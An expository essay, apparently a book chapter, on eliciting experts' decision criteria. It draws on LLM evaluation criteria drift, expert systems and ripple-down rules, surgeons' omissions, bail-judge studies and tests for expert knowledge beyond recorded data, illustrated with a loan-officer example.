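Two of the developers chose to grade some answers before they looked at any criteria. The others started with criteria, but at least one regretted it and said the program should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

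Five developers changed their minds about their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad answer they had not thought of, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, had required that everything the model picked out be a proper noun, such as "Nike". They first rejected any answer that broke this rule, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

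Other criteria had more than one meaning. All nine developers wanted no items with hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol. The check matched the second developer's grades but not the first's, and the first could refine the criterion only after grading several answers.

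This makes it hard to write all the rules first and test them afterwards, because people need criteria to grade cases but partly work out those criteria by grading. A rule they write at the start may accurately describe a standard they have abandoned by the end.

The grades then become unreliable as a test. Suppose a developer grades 20 answers, six of which contain two proper nouns and one other word. The developer marks the first three of these six as bad, then decides that only most of the words need to be proper nouns, and marks the other three as good. The rules "all must be proper nouns" and "most must be proper nouns" now each conflict with three of the grades. No rule based on the number of proper nouns can match more than 17 of the 20 grades, although each grade was correct by the standard the developer held at the time.

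One developer made the opposite mistake, twice marking an answer as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't believe it was bad. This would have made their grades easier for a rule to match but less accurate as a record of their opinion.

The same problem may have affected the filter experiment. Participants marked their 100 test comments before building their filters, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reading more comments might have changed their criteria. A filter that perfectly matched someone's final opinion could then have scored lower because the test comments were marked according to their first one. The problem can also affect policy capturing, because it usually fits a single set of weights to all of a person's decisions.

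Developers may change their criteria for different reasons. One who had never considered hashtags may have been deciding how to treat them for the first time, as the loan officer would be with the self-employed builder. Another may have known all along what they wanted but found the right words only when they saw an answer that broke the rule. It is hard to tell these cases apart in the experiment, because the developer would have revised the written criterion in both.

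The proper-noun example suggests a third, more worrying reason. The two developers relaxed their standard after seeing what the model tended to produce. That may have been sensible if the standard was too strict, but people can also get used to poor work. A lender would not want an officer to relax a limit on risky loans just because many of the week's applications exceeded it.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have allowed the developers to settle on final criteria, because the criteria depended on the answers they happened to see, and a new model would produce different answers. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common errors, and to courts, which keep meeting new kinds of cases. The comparison is plausible, but a 40-minute session cannot show how criteria develop over months. The developers were also new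 to the task. A loan officer who has read thousands of files has already met most of the common surprises, and would probably change their criteria less.

People still have reason to choose the criteria themselves. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria that people had chosen, with an earlier program that chose its own. Both programs had to find the bad descriptions among 100 that a language model had written for Amazon products. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the earlier program's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical conversations, the two programs performed equally well, but EvalGen needed three checks and the earlier program needed five.

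Shankar and colleagues recommend that people write criteria and grade cases at the same time, and return to earlier grades when a criterion changes. The lender would ask the officer for a few rules, apply them to perhaps 20 old applications, and let the officer correct both the rules and the decisions before moving on to another 20. If the officer changes the rule about recovering incomes while working on the third batch, somebody has to recheck the first two.

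## What expert systems and interviews with experts have shown

Engineers already worked in rounds like these in the 1970s, when they built *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually as written rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described the job of the *knowledge engineer*, who gets knowledge from the specialist and turns it into a program. He considered acquiring that knowledge one of the important problems of the work.

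### How engineers built an expert system

A typical project went through these steps:

1. The engineer interviewed the specialist, and perhaps asked them to think aloud or to sort cards that described cases.
2. The engineer wrote down what the specialist had said as rules.
3. The program applied the rules to test cases, and the specialist pointed out the wrong conclusions.
4. The engineer asked what was wrong with the rules, changed them and ran the cases again.

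According to the survey *Expert systems in UK business*, most projects took between three months and two years of one person's time, not counting later maintenance.

Getting knowledge from experts was often the slowest part of building an expert system, and engineers called this the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) defines it as the difficulty of acquiring knowledge from experts who are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to articulate everything relevant. Only the inability to articulate has much to do with the nature of judgement. Unavailability, for example, can be a staffing problem. If the best loan officer is too busy for interviews, a lender can hire somebody to cover their files.

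Errors can also arise after a good interview, because the engineer may misunderstand the expert's explanation or write a rule that does not match it. In testing, these errors look the same as those that arise because the expert misunderstands their own reasoning or struggles to put it into words.

### A thyroid system that nobody could finish

GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. From 1984 it added comments to laboratory reports on thyroid hormones, to help general practitioners interpret the results. Richards notes that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and that it was maintained until at least 1989. It interpreted about 6,000 reports a year and grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

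*Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) reports that the rules never settled down, even though the equipment that produced the hormone measurements stayed the same throughout. After years of maintenance there was always another major insight, conceptual mistake or important addition. Rules that began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge became long and confusing.

Menzies asked whether the system was getting closer to completion. If it gained 100 rules every year, there would be no sign of an end. If its growth was logarithmic, it might gain 100 rules between the first and second years, another 100 by the fourth year and another 100 by the eighth. The record fits either pattern, and the institute retired the system before there was enough data to tell which was right. Menzies took logarithmic growth as a sign that the rules were approaching the truth, but a logarithmic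 curve never stops rising, so it would show only that additions were becoming rarer.

We would expect endless additions if no complete rule exists, but a very long complete rule could also explain them. Suppose an unusual combination of results turns up once in 10,000 reports. At 6,000 reports a year, the engineers would wait an average of 20 months to see it. With a few hundred such combinations, they would still be adding rules after many years, even if the pathologists had a settled answer for each one.

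Menzies also describes an experiment by Catlett in which a program learned decision trees for 11 problems, using either all the examples or a random half. The trees learned from all the examples were always more accurate, but the average reduction in error was only 0.97%, while the average tree grew by 53%. Menzies takes this as further evidence that a model can always improve with experience. But these trees grew without any tacit knowledge or interviews being involved, so a growing set of rules is weak evidence that an expert is unable to explain something.

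Experts may also lose track of what they meant. In a study by Shaw that Menzies recounts, geologists wrote down their knowledge and reviewed it 12 weeks later. One understood only three-fifths of her own work. She understood 31% of a colleague's and agreed with 8% of it. Menzies chose these figures to show how low the scores could go, so they are not typical. Still, if a geologist could not follow all of her own rules after 12 weeks, an engineer with no training in geology could easily have misread them.

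### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons have to describe their work to train others, so researchers can measure more directly what experts omit by comparing a surgeon's description with a full list of the steps in an operation. Researchers can also test *cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interview methods for drawing out the judgements behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) outlines a three-part version in which the interviewer diagrams the task, asks for examples of expertise in action, and then explores a simulated incident in depth with the expert.

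In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments. The researchers interviewed the remaining surgeon, chosen at random, using cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved the final description.

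The surgeons who described the operation unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Clark and colleagues found that cognitive task analysis was about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods. But only one surgeon had the structured interview, so the comparison cannot separate the method's benefit from that surgeon's skill at explaining. The eleventh surgeon's approval helps rule out mistakes, but a reviewer who performs the steps automatically may not notice that one is missing.

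*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used a better design, because the same surgeons gave descriptions with and without help. Three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed and transcribed the lessons, then interviewed each expert. They also recruited three more surgeons for cognitive task analysis and drew up a full list of 46 steps. The table gives the average number of steps that the experts omitted while teaching.

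| Type of step | Steps on the full list | Average omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts also usually failed to explain technique, describing how to carry out only 13% of the actions on the list.

Each interview began with free recall, in which the experts mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 steps. Prompts from the interviewer raised the average to 31. The experts evidently knew the 11 additional steps and could put them into words, so an inability to describe them doesn't explain why the experts first left them out. The 15 steps still missing are harder to interpret. An expert might have been unable to describe a step, might have forgotten it again, or might not perform the operation that way.

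These are averages for three experts at one university. With five decision steps each, 73% means 11 omissions out of a possible 15, so one more or one fewer would change the figure by almost seven percentage points. The researchers also worked from transcripts, so a movement that a surgeon demonstrated silently would count as an omission even though the trainee had seen it.

The full list also came from surgeons, so it may be incomplete too. Suppose there are really 48 steps, and a surgeon in a structured interview has a two-thirds chance of mentioning each one. If these chances are independent, there is a 1 in 27 chance that all three surgeons miss a given step, so their combined list will lack about two steps. But the chances are probably not independent, because practice makes the same movements automatic for everyone. A step that all surgeons perform without thinking could be missing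 from every interview and from the list, in which case the experts omitted even more than the table shows. On the other hand, if the list includes one surgeon's personal habits, the other surgeons were right to leave them out.

The list also names decision steps without explaining how to make the decisions. It helps to note that the surgeon must decide whether to enlarge an incision, but a machine would need a rule for identifying which incisions are too small.

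*The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* concludes that, with the right motivation, elicitation "need not be a serious problem". It describes an informal experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. They agreed on draft rules, though the article acknowledges that these were far from complete. Agreeing on a draft may be the easy part, since the history of GARVAN-ES1 suggests that the difficult cases appear later.

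An incomplete account can be enough when a person uses it. Militello describes how interviews about real sepsis cases supplied scenarios and warning signs for a training programme at a children's hospital. She reports that the training improved both the recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes. A doctor who has learned the warning signs can use their own judgement where the list is incomplete, but a program that applies the same list cannot.

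### Correcting a rule where it failed

The people who maintained GARVAN-ES1 became frustrated with editing a large set of tangled rules. Richards explains that they noticed how the institute's experts behaved at work. An expert would look at a case and make a recommendation, then point to a few features of the case if somebody asked for a reason. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen based a method called *ripple-down rules* on this behaviour. It does without the long interviews at the start, and the experts add the rules themselves while the system is in use:

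1. The system begins with one default conclusion for every case.
2. The expert reviews the system's conclusions on real cases as they come in.
3. If a conclusion is wrong, the expert supplies the right one.
4. The system retrieves the case that prompted the faulty rule, known as its *cornerstone case*, and the expert names something that distinguishes the new case from it.
5. The system adds this difference as an exception to the faulty rule, and stores the new case as the exception's own cornerstone.

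The system considers an exception only after the rule above it has applied. In the original version, nobody deletes or rewrites a rule.

Suppose a lender starts with the default "approve" and the officer reviews three applicants in turn. Declan now has a letter from his employer, and the lender has added a field for it.

| | Aoife | Declan | Conor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan ÷ past income | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
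| Deposit | Small | Large | Small |
| Letter confirming a higher salary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Job | Permanent | Permanent | Temporary |
| System's conclusion | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Officer's conclusion | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Reason the officer gives | Loan over 3.5 times income | Letter | Temporary job |

The system approves Aoife by default. The officer corrects this by adding the income limit, which then causes the system to reject Declan. To fix that, the officer compares Declan with Aoife and picks out the letter. The new exception lets Conor through, so the officer compares him with Declan and picks out the temporary job. The system now contains:

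- approve
  - unless loan ÷ income > 3.5, then reject
    - unless a letter confirms a higher salary, then approve
      - unless the job is temporary, then reject

Nora's loan is 3.4 times her income. If her job were temporary, the system would still approve her, because it considers the type of job only for applicants whose loan is over the income limit and who have a letter. The rule is this narrow because the officer said "temporary job" when explaining what was wrong with Conor's application.

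The three corrections add up to an ordinary rule in OR-of-ANDs form:

reject if (loan ÷ income > 3.5 AND no letter) OR (loan ÷ income > 3.5 AND letter AND temporary job)

The officer did not have to write this, or even understand it. Each correction required a decision about one applicant and one relevant difference.

The officer can still pick a bad difference. Declan also has a larger deposit than Aoife, and if the officer had picked that, the system would have approved the next applicant with a large deposit and no prospect of a higher income. The officer would then have had to add an exception to the exception. Richards reports that in simulations and studies of real use, corrections rarely go more than two or three levels deep. In versions that allow several conclusions about one case, the expert may have to enter the same correction in several places, although commercial versions can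 copy it automatically.

### The record in pathology laboratories

When engineers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, its 650 rules became about 550 simpler ones. They could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. Some of that gain probably came from hindsight, since they already knew from the old system which distinctions mattered.

St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney then used the method in a system called PEIRS. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book by Compton and Byeong Ho Kang, describes how a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them after the system was in routine use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. Menzies gives its accuracy as 99%. PEIRS went out of use after about four years because the hospital's new information system could not exchange cases with it.

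Some of the same people founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to laboratories. A set of slides titled *Ripple Down Rules* summarises its logs from one large pathology practice:

| | |
|---|---|
| Reports interpreted | 6,302,456 |
| Rules added | 16,558 |
| Total time spent adding rules | 353 hours |
| Average time per rule | 77 seconds |

That is about one new rule for every 380 reports. Compton and Kang's appendix also describes a set of 3,000 rules that pathologists built over eight years. They spent about 28 hours on it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, or no more than about two minutes per rule. Richards adds that the time per rule does not increase as the system grows, even with thousands of rules. In a traditional system it does, because the engineer has to check that each change has not upset some other part.

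Compton and Kang explain that adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed the feature that makes the system's comment wrong and only has to select it on the screen. The 77 seconds therefore leave out most of the thinking, as well as the work of connecting the system to the laboratory's records and deciding which features it can use.

The slides give an error rate of 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets and a question mark beside the word "error". These figures are open to doubt because pathologists can correct only the mistakes they see. The company later reported that its customers issue more than 80% of patient-specific reports without a person checking them. A mistake in one of those reports may be found only if a doctor complains.

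The logs show that busy specialists can build and maintain thousands of rules, which is impressive given how GARVAN-ES1 ended up. But no laboratory in this record built the same system twice, once with ripple-down rules and once through structured interviews. The pathologists who adopted the method may also have been unusually keen, or their reports unusually easy to interpret.

Failures are also less likely to appear in the record. Compton and Kang list only systems that reached routine use, and all but one involved a key person who had worked with the method before. Compton has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. The appendix includes one company that failed, Erudine, which used the approach to replace old software and once had more than 70 staff. It apparently collapsed because large customers did not pay. Compton and Kang speculate that the method may also have suited its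 work less well, since some of the old programs produced complex results that an analyst had to construct by hand.

IBM researchers compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses, including ripple-down rules, a decision tree and another statistical method. All performed similarly on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from across India. This is good evidence that rules written by people can cover cases that the training data do not. We can learn little about interviews from this comparison, because none of the methods relied on them.

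Tallis, Kim and Gil (2001), in *User studies of knowledge acquisition tools*, wrote that knowledge acquisition research needed a methodical way to evaluate its tools. Experts' time is expensive, so *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* used simulated experts instead, which made large tests possible. Because a simulated expert is a program that already follows a fixed procedure, these tests can show how efficiently ripple-down rules capture such a procedure, but not whether human experts follow one.

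### Reporting a rule or justifying a decision

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blame the trouble with GARVAN-ES1 on a misunderstanding of what experts were telling the engineers. In their view, experts justify their decisions but never report how they reached them. Each justification depends on who is asking and which alternatives are under discussion. It is accurate in that context but goes wrong when an engineer stores it as a general rule.

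The officer's remarks about Declan fit this description. His letter explains why he got a loan when Aoife did not, and his permanent job explains why he got one when Conor did not. Both explanations are correct, but a programmer who wrote "approve if the job is permanent" would approve Aoife as well.

A rival view is that experts do have general rules, which better interviews would recover. The cricothyrotomy study partly supports this, since prompting recovered some of the missing steps. Menzies also cites a project in which developers used a kit of 13 ready-made problem-solving methods, such as "classify" and "schedule", to build nine applications in 1 to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without the kit. If knowledge depended entirely on context, methods from old projects should not have been so useful in new ones. Menzies objects that the project had poor control over what the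 developers produced, so the faster applications may not have been equivalent to the slower ones.

Compton and Jansen's "never" is hard to accept. The home-seekers in Morris and colleagues' experiments reported their weights far too accurately to have been inventing justifications, even if most misreported how they had combined them. The claim is more plausible for exceptions. An expert may not have thought about temporary jobs until somebody like Conor applied, and so had no existing rule about them to report.

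The success of ripple-down rules fits either view, because an officer could easily point out what distinguishes Conor from Declan whether they carried a complete rule in their head or worked out the answer on the spot. A lender could learn more by asking the officer to explain the same decision twice, a few weeks apart, comparing the applicant with different people each time, and then turning each explanation into a general rule. If the two rules give the same decisions on new files, the officer probably has a standing rule. If they give different decisions, the officer may have been justifying the decision in context, although the officer's views could also have changed.

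Ripple-down rules depend on the expert and the system having the same information. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) reports that medical expert systems seem to have been most successful at interpreting laboratory data. The Garvan Institute's archive of thyroid cases has 29 fields, including the patient's age and sex, whether the patient is pregnant, and whether they take thyroxine or have had thyroid surgery. A pathologist who comments on a report rarely meets the patient and works largely from such fields, so the system can use almost any difference the pathologist notices. The loan officer, by contrast, may have learned about Declan's return to work in conversation. If the lender had no field for the letter, Declan's only recorded advantages over Aoife would be his large deposit and a slightly smaller loan for his income. The officer would then have to give the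 system a false reason or leave the mistake uncorrected.

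## What people see that the training data leave out

An officer in that position may have a simple rule and know exactly what it is. Suppose 100 people with irregular incomes apply for loans, and their files are otherwise alike. The officer approves the 60 who have a relative who has promised to cover missed payments, and rejects the other 40. The files have no field for such promises.

A machine that has only the file must give all 100 the same answer. Its best option is to approve everyone, and it then disagrees with the officer 40 times. It can do better if the file also shows who shares an address with a relative:

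| | Shared address | No shared address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative's backing | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| No backing | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Approving only the applicants with a shared address produces 20 mistakes. It turns down ten people with backing and gives loans to ten without it.

More data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 applicants in these proportions, the best rule would still get 20,000 wrong. As with Declan's letter, policy capturing would give weight to a recorded substitute, here the shared address, so the officer would wrongly seem to have poor self-insight. The substitute can also stop working. If rents rise and more adults move in with parents who cannot afford to back them, the address rule will approve more people whom the officer would reject.

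These counts treat the officer as always right, but the lender wants its loans repaid, and a relative's promise may do little to ensure that. The officer may also have other aims. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* that bankers may care about their relationships with clients as well as about risk. An officer who overrules the machine may therefore know something useful, be distracted by something irrelevant, or have a different aim. Bail hearings are a good place to tell these apart, because the law gives the judge a narrow aim.

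### Bail judges and the people they jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges are supposed to base this on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, and in New York the only question was whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 such decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict failures to appear from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. The judges had most of this information and could also see how defendants behaved and what they were wearing.

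Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%. They might have had good reasons to trust those particular people, but 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

The effect of letting the program make all the decisions is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but the data do not record. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and the judge jails the 20 with tattoos. Of the 80 who go free, eight fail to appear. A researcher who assumes that the other 20 would have behaved the same way will expect only two more failures. If the tattoo is a warning sign, 12 of those 20 might have failed to appear. The researcher would then greatly overestimate how well a program that released all 100 would perform.

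Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Starting with the people the most lenient judges had released, the researchers worked out which of them the program would jail to match the next fifth's release rate. All of these people had gone free, so the researchers knew how each had behaved.

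Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have cut failures to appear by 20.1%. The stricter judges jailed the same number of extra people but cut failures to appear by only 9.9%. All of the program's extra jailings would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' did.

This comparison could overstate the program's performance if the most lenient judges were unusually good at using information the data leave out. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggest, and a model trained on those people would underestimate the risk of defendants released by other judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions for the other judges' defendants were about right.

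They also estimated what would happen if the program ranked everyone, which would free some people whom judges had jailed. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, they would fall by about 14%, which is 58% of the original gain.

### Useful information and noise

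Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges learned something useful from looking at defendants. They trained a second program to imitate the judges by predicting from the recorded facts whom they would release. The program did much better than the judges, although it had no access to what they saw in court. If the judges had made good use of what they saw, they should have done better than the program. Whatever led them away from their usual pattern, perhaps a bad mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on the whole.

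An overall result like this could hide a few judges who used the extra information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for them in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. The comparison has four steps:

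1. For each judge, calculate how many of the people they released failed to appear or were arrested again.
2. Find the risk score at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as that judge.
3. Estimate how many of the people below that score would commit such misconduct if they all went free.
4. Compare the two misconduct rates.

Without the second step, a judge could seem more accurate than the algorithm just by jailing more people. The third step deals with the missing outcomes. When a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers can see how that whole group behaves. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, the result also applies to other judges' defendants. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extend the trend to a release rate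 of 100%.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, although the 69% figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were not just lucky, since judges' results in the first half of their cases helped to predict their results in the second half.

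The researchers then divided the judges into a weaker and a stronger group. Because the estimates for individual judges are uncertain, the stronger group includes anyone with more than a 10% chance of being at least as good as the algorithm. Some of its members may therefore be worse than the algorithm.

| | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | 3.5 percentage points higher | 1.5 percentage points lower |
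| Results compared with an imitation of their own decisions | Worse | Better |
| Release rate after an alarming but unrelated case | 5.6 percentage points lower | No clear change |

Both groups used the facts in the algorithm in almost the same way, and imitations based on those facts performed about equally well, so the difference between the groups probably came from how they used other information. In the alarming cases in the last row, a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. The weaker judges became harsher for several shifts after such a case, even though it gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

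In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race. People do not always describe accurately how they weigh such factors, but court records partly support these answers. The stronger judges more often released people on conditions related to drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail.

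Both studies could be unfair to judges who cared about something other than misconduct. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, and got similar results. They also found that the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have been giving up accuracy for fairness. A loan officer's aims are often less clearly defined, so a lender would have to decide what it wants from its officers before it could count their mistakes.

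### Recording the missing fact

Some of the information the bail algorithm lacked was already written down. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually made their decisions before the hearing, from a report that contained the risk score. The report might also include the fact that a defendant was homeless or had no telephone, or a court officer's opinion that they were a danger to others. The algorithm used none of this, although someone could have entered it as data.

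With a new field for a relative's backing, the rule "Approve if a relative backs the loan" would match all 100 of the officer's decisions on applicants with irregular incomes. But somebody would have to ask every applicant about their relatives. If officers asked only the people they were already inclined to approve, an empty field would often mean that nobody had asked, and the machine would treat it as a lack of backing.

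It can also be hard to know which facts to record. Angelova and colleagues turned the additional facts in the reports into data and used them to build new imitations of the judges. These reproduced at most 0.2 of the 1.5 percentage points by which the stronger judges beat the algorithm. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the advantage came from facts the researchers had not coded or from combinations of facts that the imitations missed.

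Adding the same facts to the model that imitates the weaker judges seems to have made it slightly worse. These judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone or who lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. A lender that adds a field should therefore check how well it predicts repayment before copying the weight that officers give it. The check may take years, because old files will not contain the new field.

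Sometimes the correct information is on record but the machine uses a wrong version of it. This happened with a risk score that child maltreatment hotline workers used to help decide which reports needed further investigation. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the system miscalculated some inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but workers could look up the correct information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

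The workers' access to the original records limited the damage from a fault in the software. Their overrides are evidence that people can notice such faults, but not that the workers' judgement was better than a correctly calculated score. Once engineers fix the calculation, this advantage disappears. Workers also used their experience and outside information to investigate some reports with low scores. Correcting the inputs would not give the machine that information.

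### Testing for information beyond the features

Before it pays for new fields or more of an officer's time, a lender can test whether officers know anything useful that the file does not record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why checking whether they are more accurate than the machine is not enough. In its example, an outcome is the sum of two numbers, X and U, plus random noise. The machine is given only X. The expert sees both numbers but uses them crudely, adding 1 for each that is positive and subtracting 1 for each that is negative.

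Suppose X is 10 and U is either 1 or −1, so the outcome is either 11 or 9. The machine predicts 10 and is always wrong by 1. The expert predicts 2 when the outcome is 11 and 0 when it is 9, and is always wrong by 9. The expert is far less accurate, but anyone who knew both predictions could work out the outcome exactly.

The test starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing, which statisticians write as

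Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's prediction and X now stands for all the recorded features. In words, once we know the features, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The test then goes through these steps:

1. Collect past cases with their features, the expert's predictions and the outcomes.
2. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or as similar as possible.
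3. Count the expert's mistakes.
4. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the mistakes again.
5. Repeat the previous step many times, for instance 1,000.
6. See how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones. If this is very rare, the expert probably knew something that the features leave out.

If two files are identical and the expert has no other information, it should make no difference which prediction goes with which file. An expert who knows more will tend to match each prediction to the right file, so swapping them will usually add mistakes.

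Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to hospitalise each one. The researchers counted an adverse outcome if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. They compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine features, including blood pressure and pulse.

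| Who goes into hospital | Share of patients hospitalised | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors still had something to contribute, although on these figures a hospital might want to replace their decisions with a cut-off of 1 or 2, which misses very few seriously ill patients and avoids many unnecessary admissions. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine features. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' two decisions made no difference to their accuracy, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or because both had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had hospitalised one patient and sent the other home,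 and only one had an adverse outcome. The doctors had hospitalised the patient with the adverse outcome in 42 of these 44 pairs. By guessing, they would have done this well about once in 18 billion attempts.

So no program using only those nine features could capture everything the doctors knew. The test does not show what the additional information was, but it could have been something easy to record, such as whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The result also gives little idea of how much the decisions could improve. The doctors hospitalised so many people that only a few pairs could show whether they could tell patients apart.

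Matching is difficult when there are many features, because few cases are alike. A lender also cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, even if an officer approved someone with an identical file. The lender could instead ask its officers to rate the risk of every loan they approve. It could then pair approved applicants with identical files and check whether those rated less risky repaid more often. This would show whether officers know more than the file contains about the people they approve, but the lender would still learn nothing about the people they reject.

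The test also assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to a setting where the expert's decision is meant to change the outcome. At Georgia State University, an early-warning system alerted advisers to students at risk, and the advisers decided how to help. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded the help they gave, choosing from a list of 20 kinds, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

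Schechtman and colleagues tested whether these choices were related to students' later grades or whether they stayed at university, after allowing for the features that an algorithm could use. Five kinds of help were related to at least one of these outcomes. Twenty independent tests would produce about one such result by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all five. The researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly based on information that the algorithm lacked. The advisers mention students' money problems, career goals and personal circumstances in their notes, so they at least had such information.

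However, this does not prove that the advisers chose well. Suppose an adviser tosses a coin to decide which of two identical students gets extra help, and the help raises that student's grades. The adviser's choice is related to the outcome, although the adviser knew nothing special about either student. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot rule out this kind of explanation. In a randomised trial, the programme as a whole increased the graduation rate by 7%, but that figure combines the effects of the alerts, the advisers' knowledge and the extra attention. The programme had no significant benefit at any of the ten other institutions in the trial.

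### Deferring the case to a person

If the missing information is too varied to fit into a field, the lender can leave some decisions to the officer. Suppose the lender cannot record relatives' backing but does have the shared addresses. The machine approves the 60 applicants with a shared address, making ten mistakes, and defers the other 40 to the officer, who finds the ten with backing and approves them. This reduces the total from 20 mistakes to ten, and the officer reviews only 40 applications. Reviewing all 100 would remove the last ten mistakes, but the machine would save no work.

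Whether deferring helps depends on how accurate the officer is. The machine alone would reject all 40 deferred applicants and be right in 30 cases. An officer who is also right three times in four would add cost without improving accuracy, and a less accurate one would make the decisions worse. Most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. Deferring only to the best judges would be more promising, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performs.

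A lender also has to decide which cases to defer. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose looking for groups of cases that the available models cannot tell apart. In such a group S, every model f in the chosen class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance, Cov, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number. So within the group, every model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcomes. The expert can help if their predictions are more strongly related to those outcomes.

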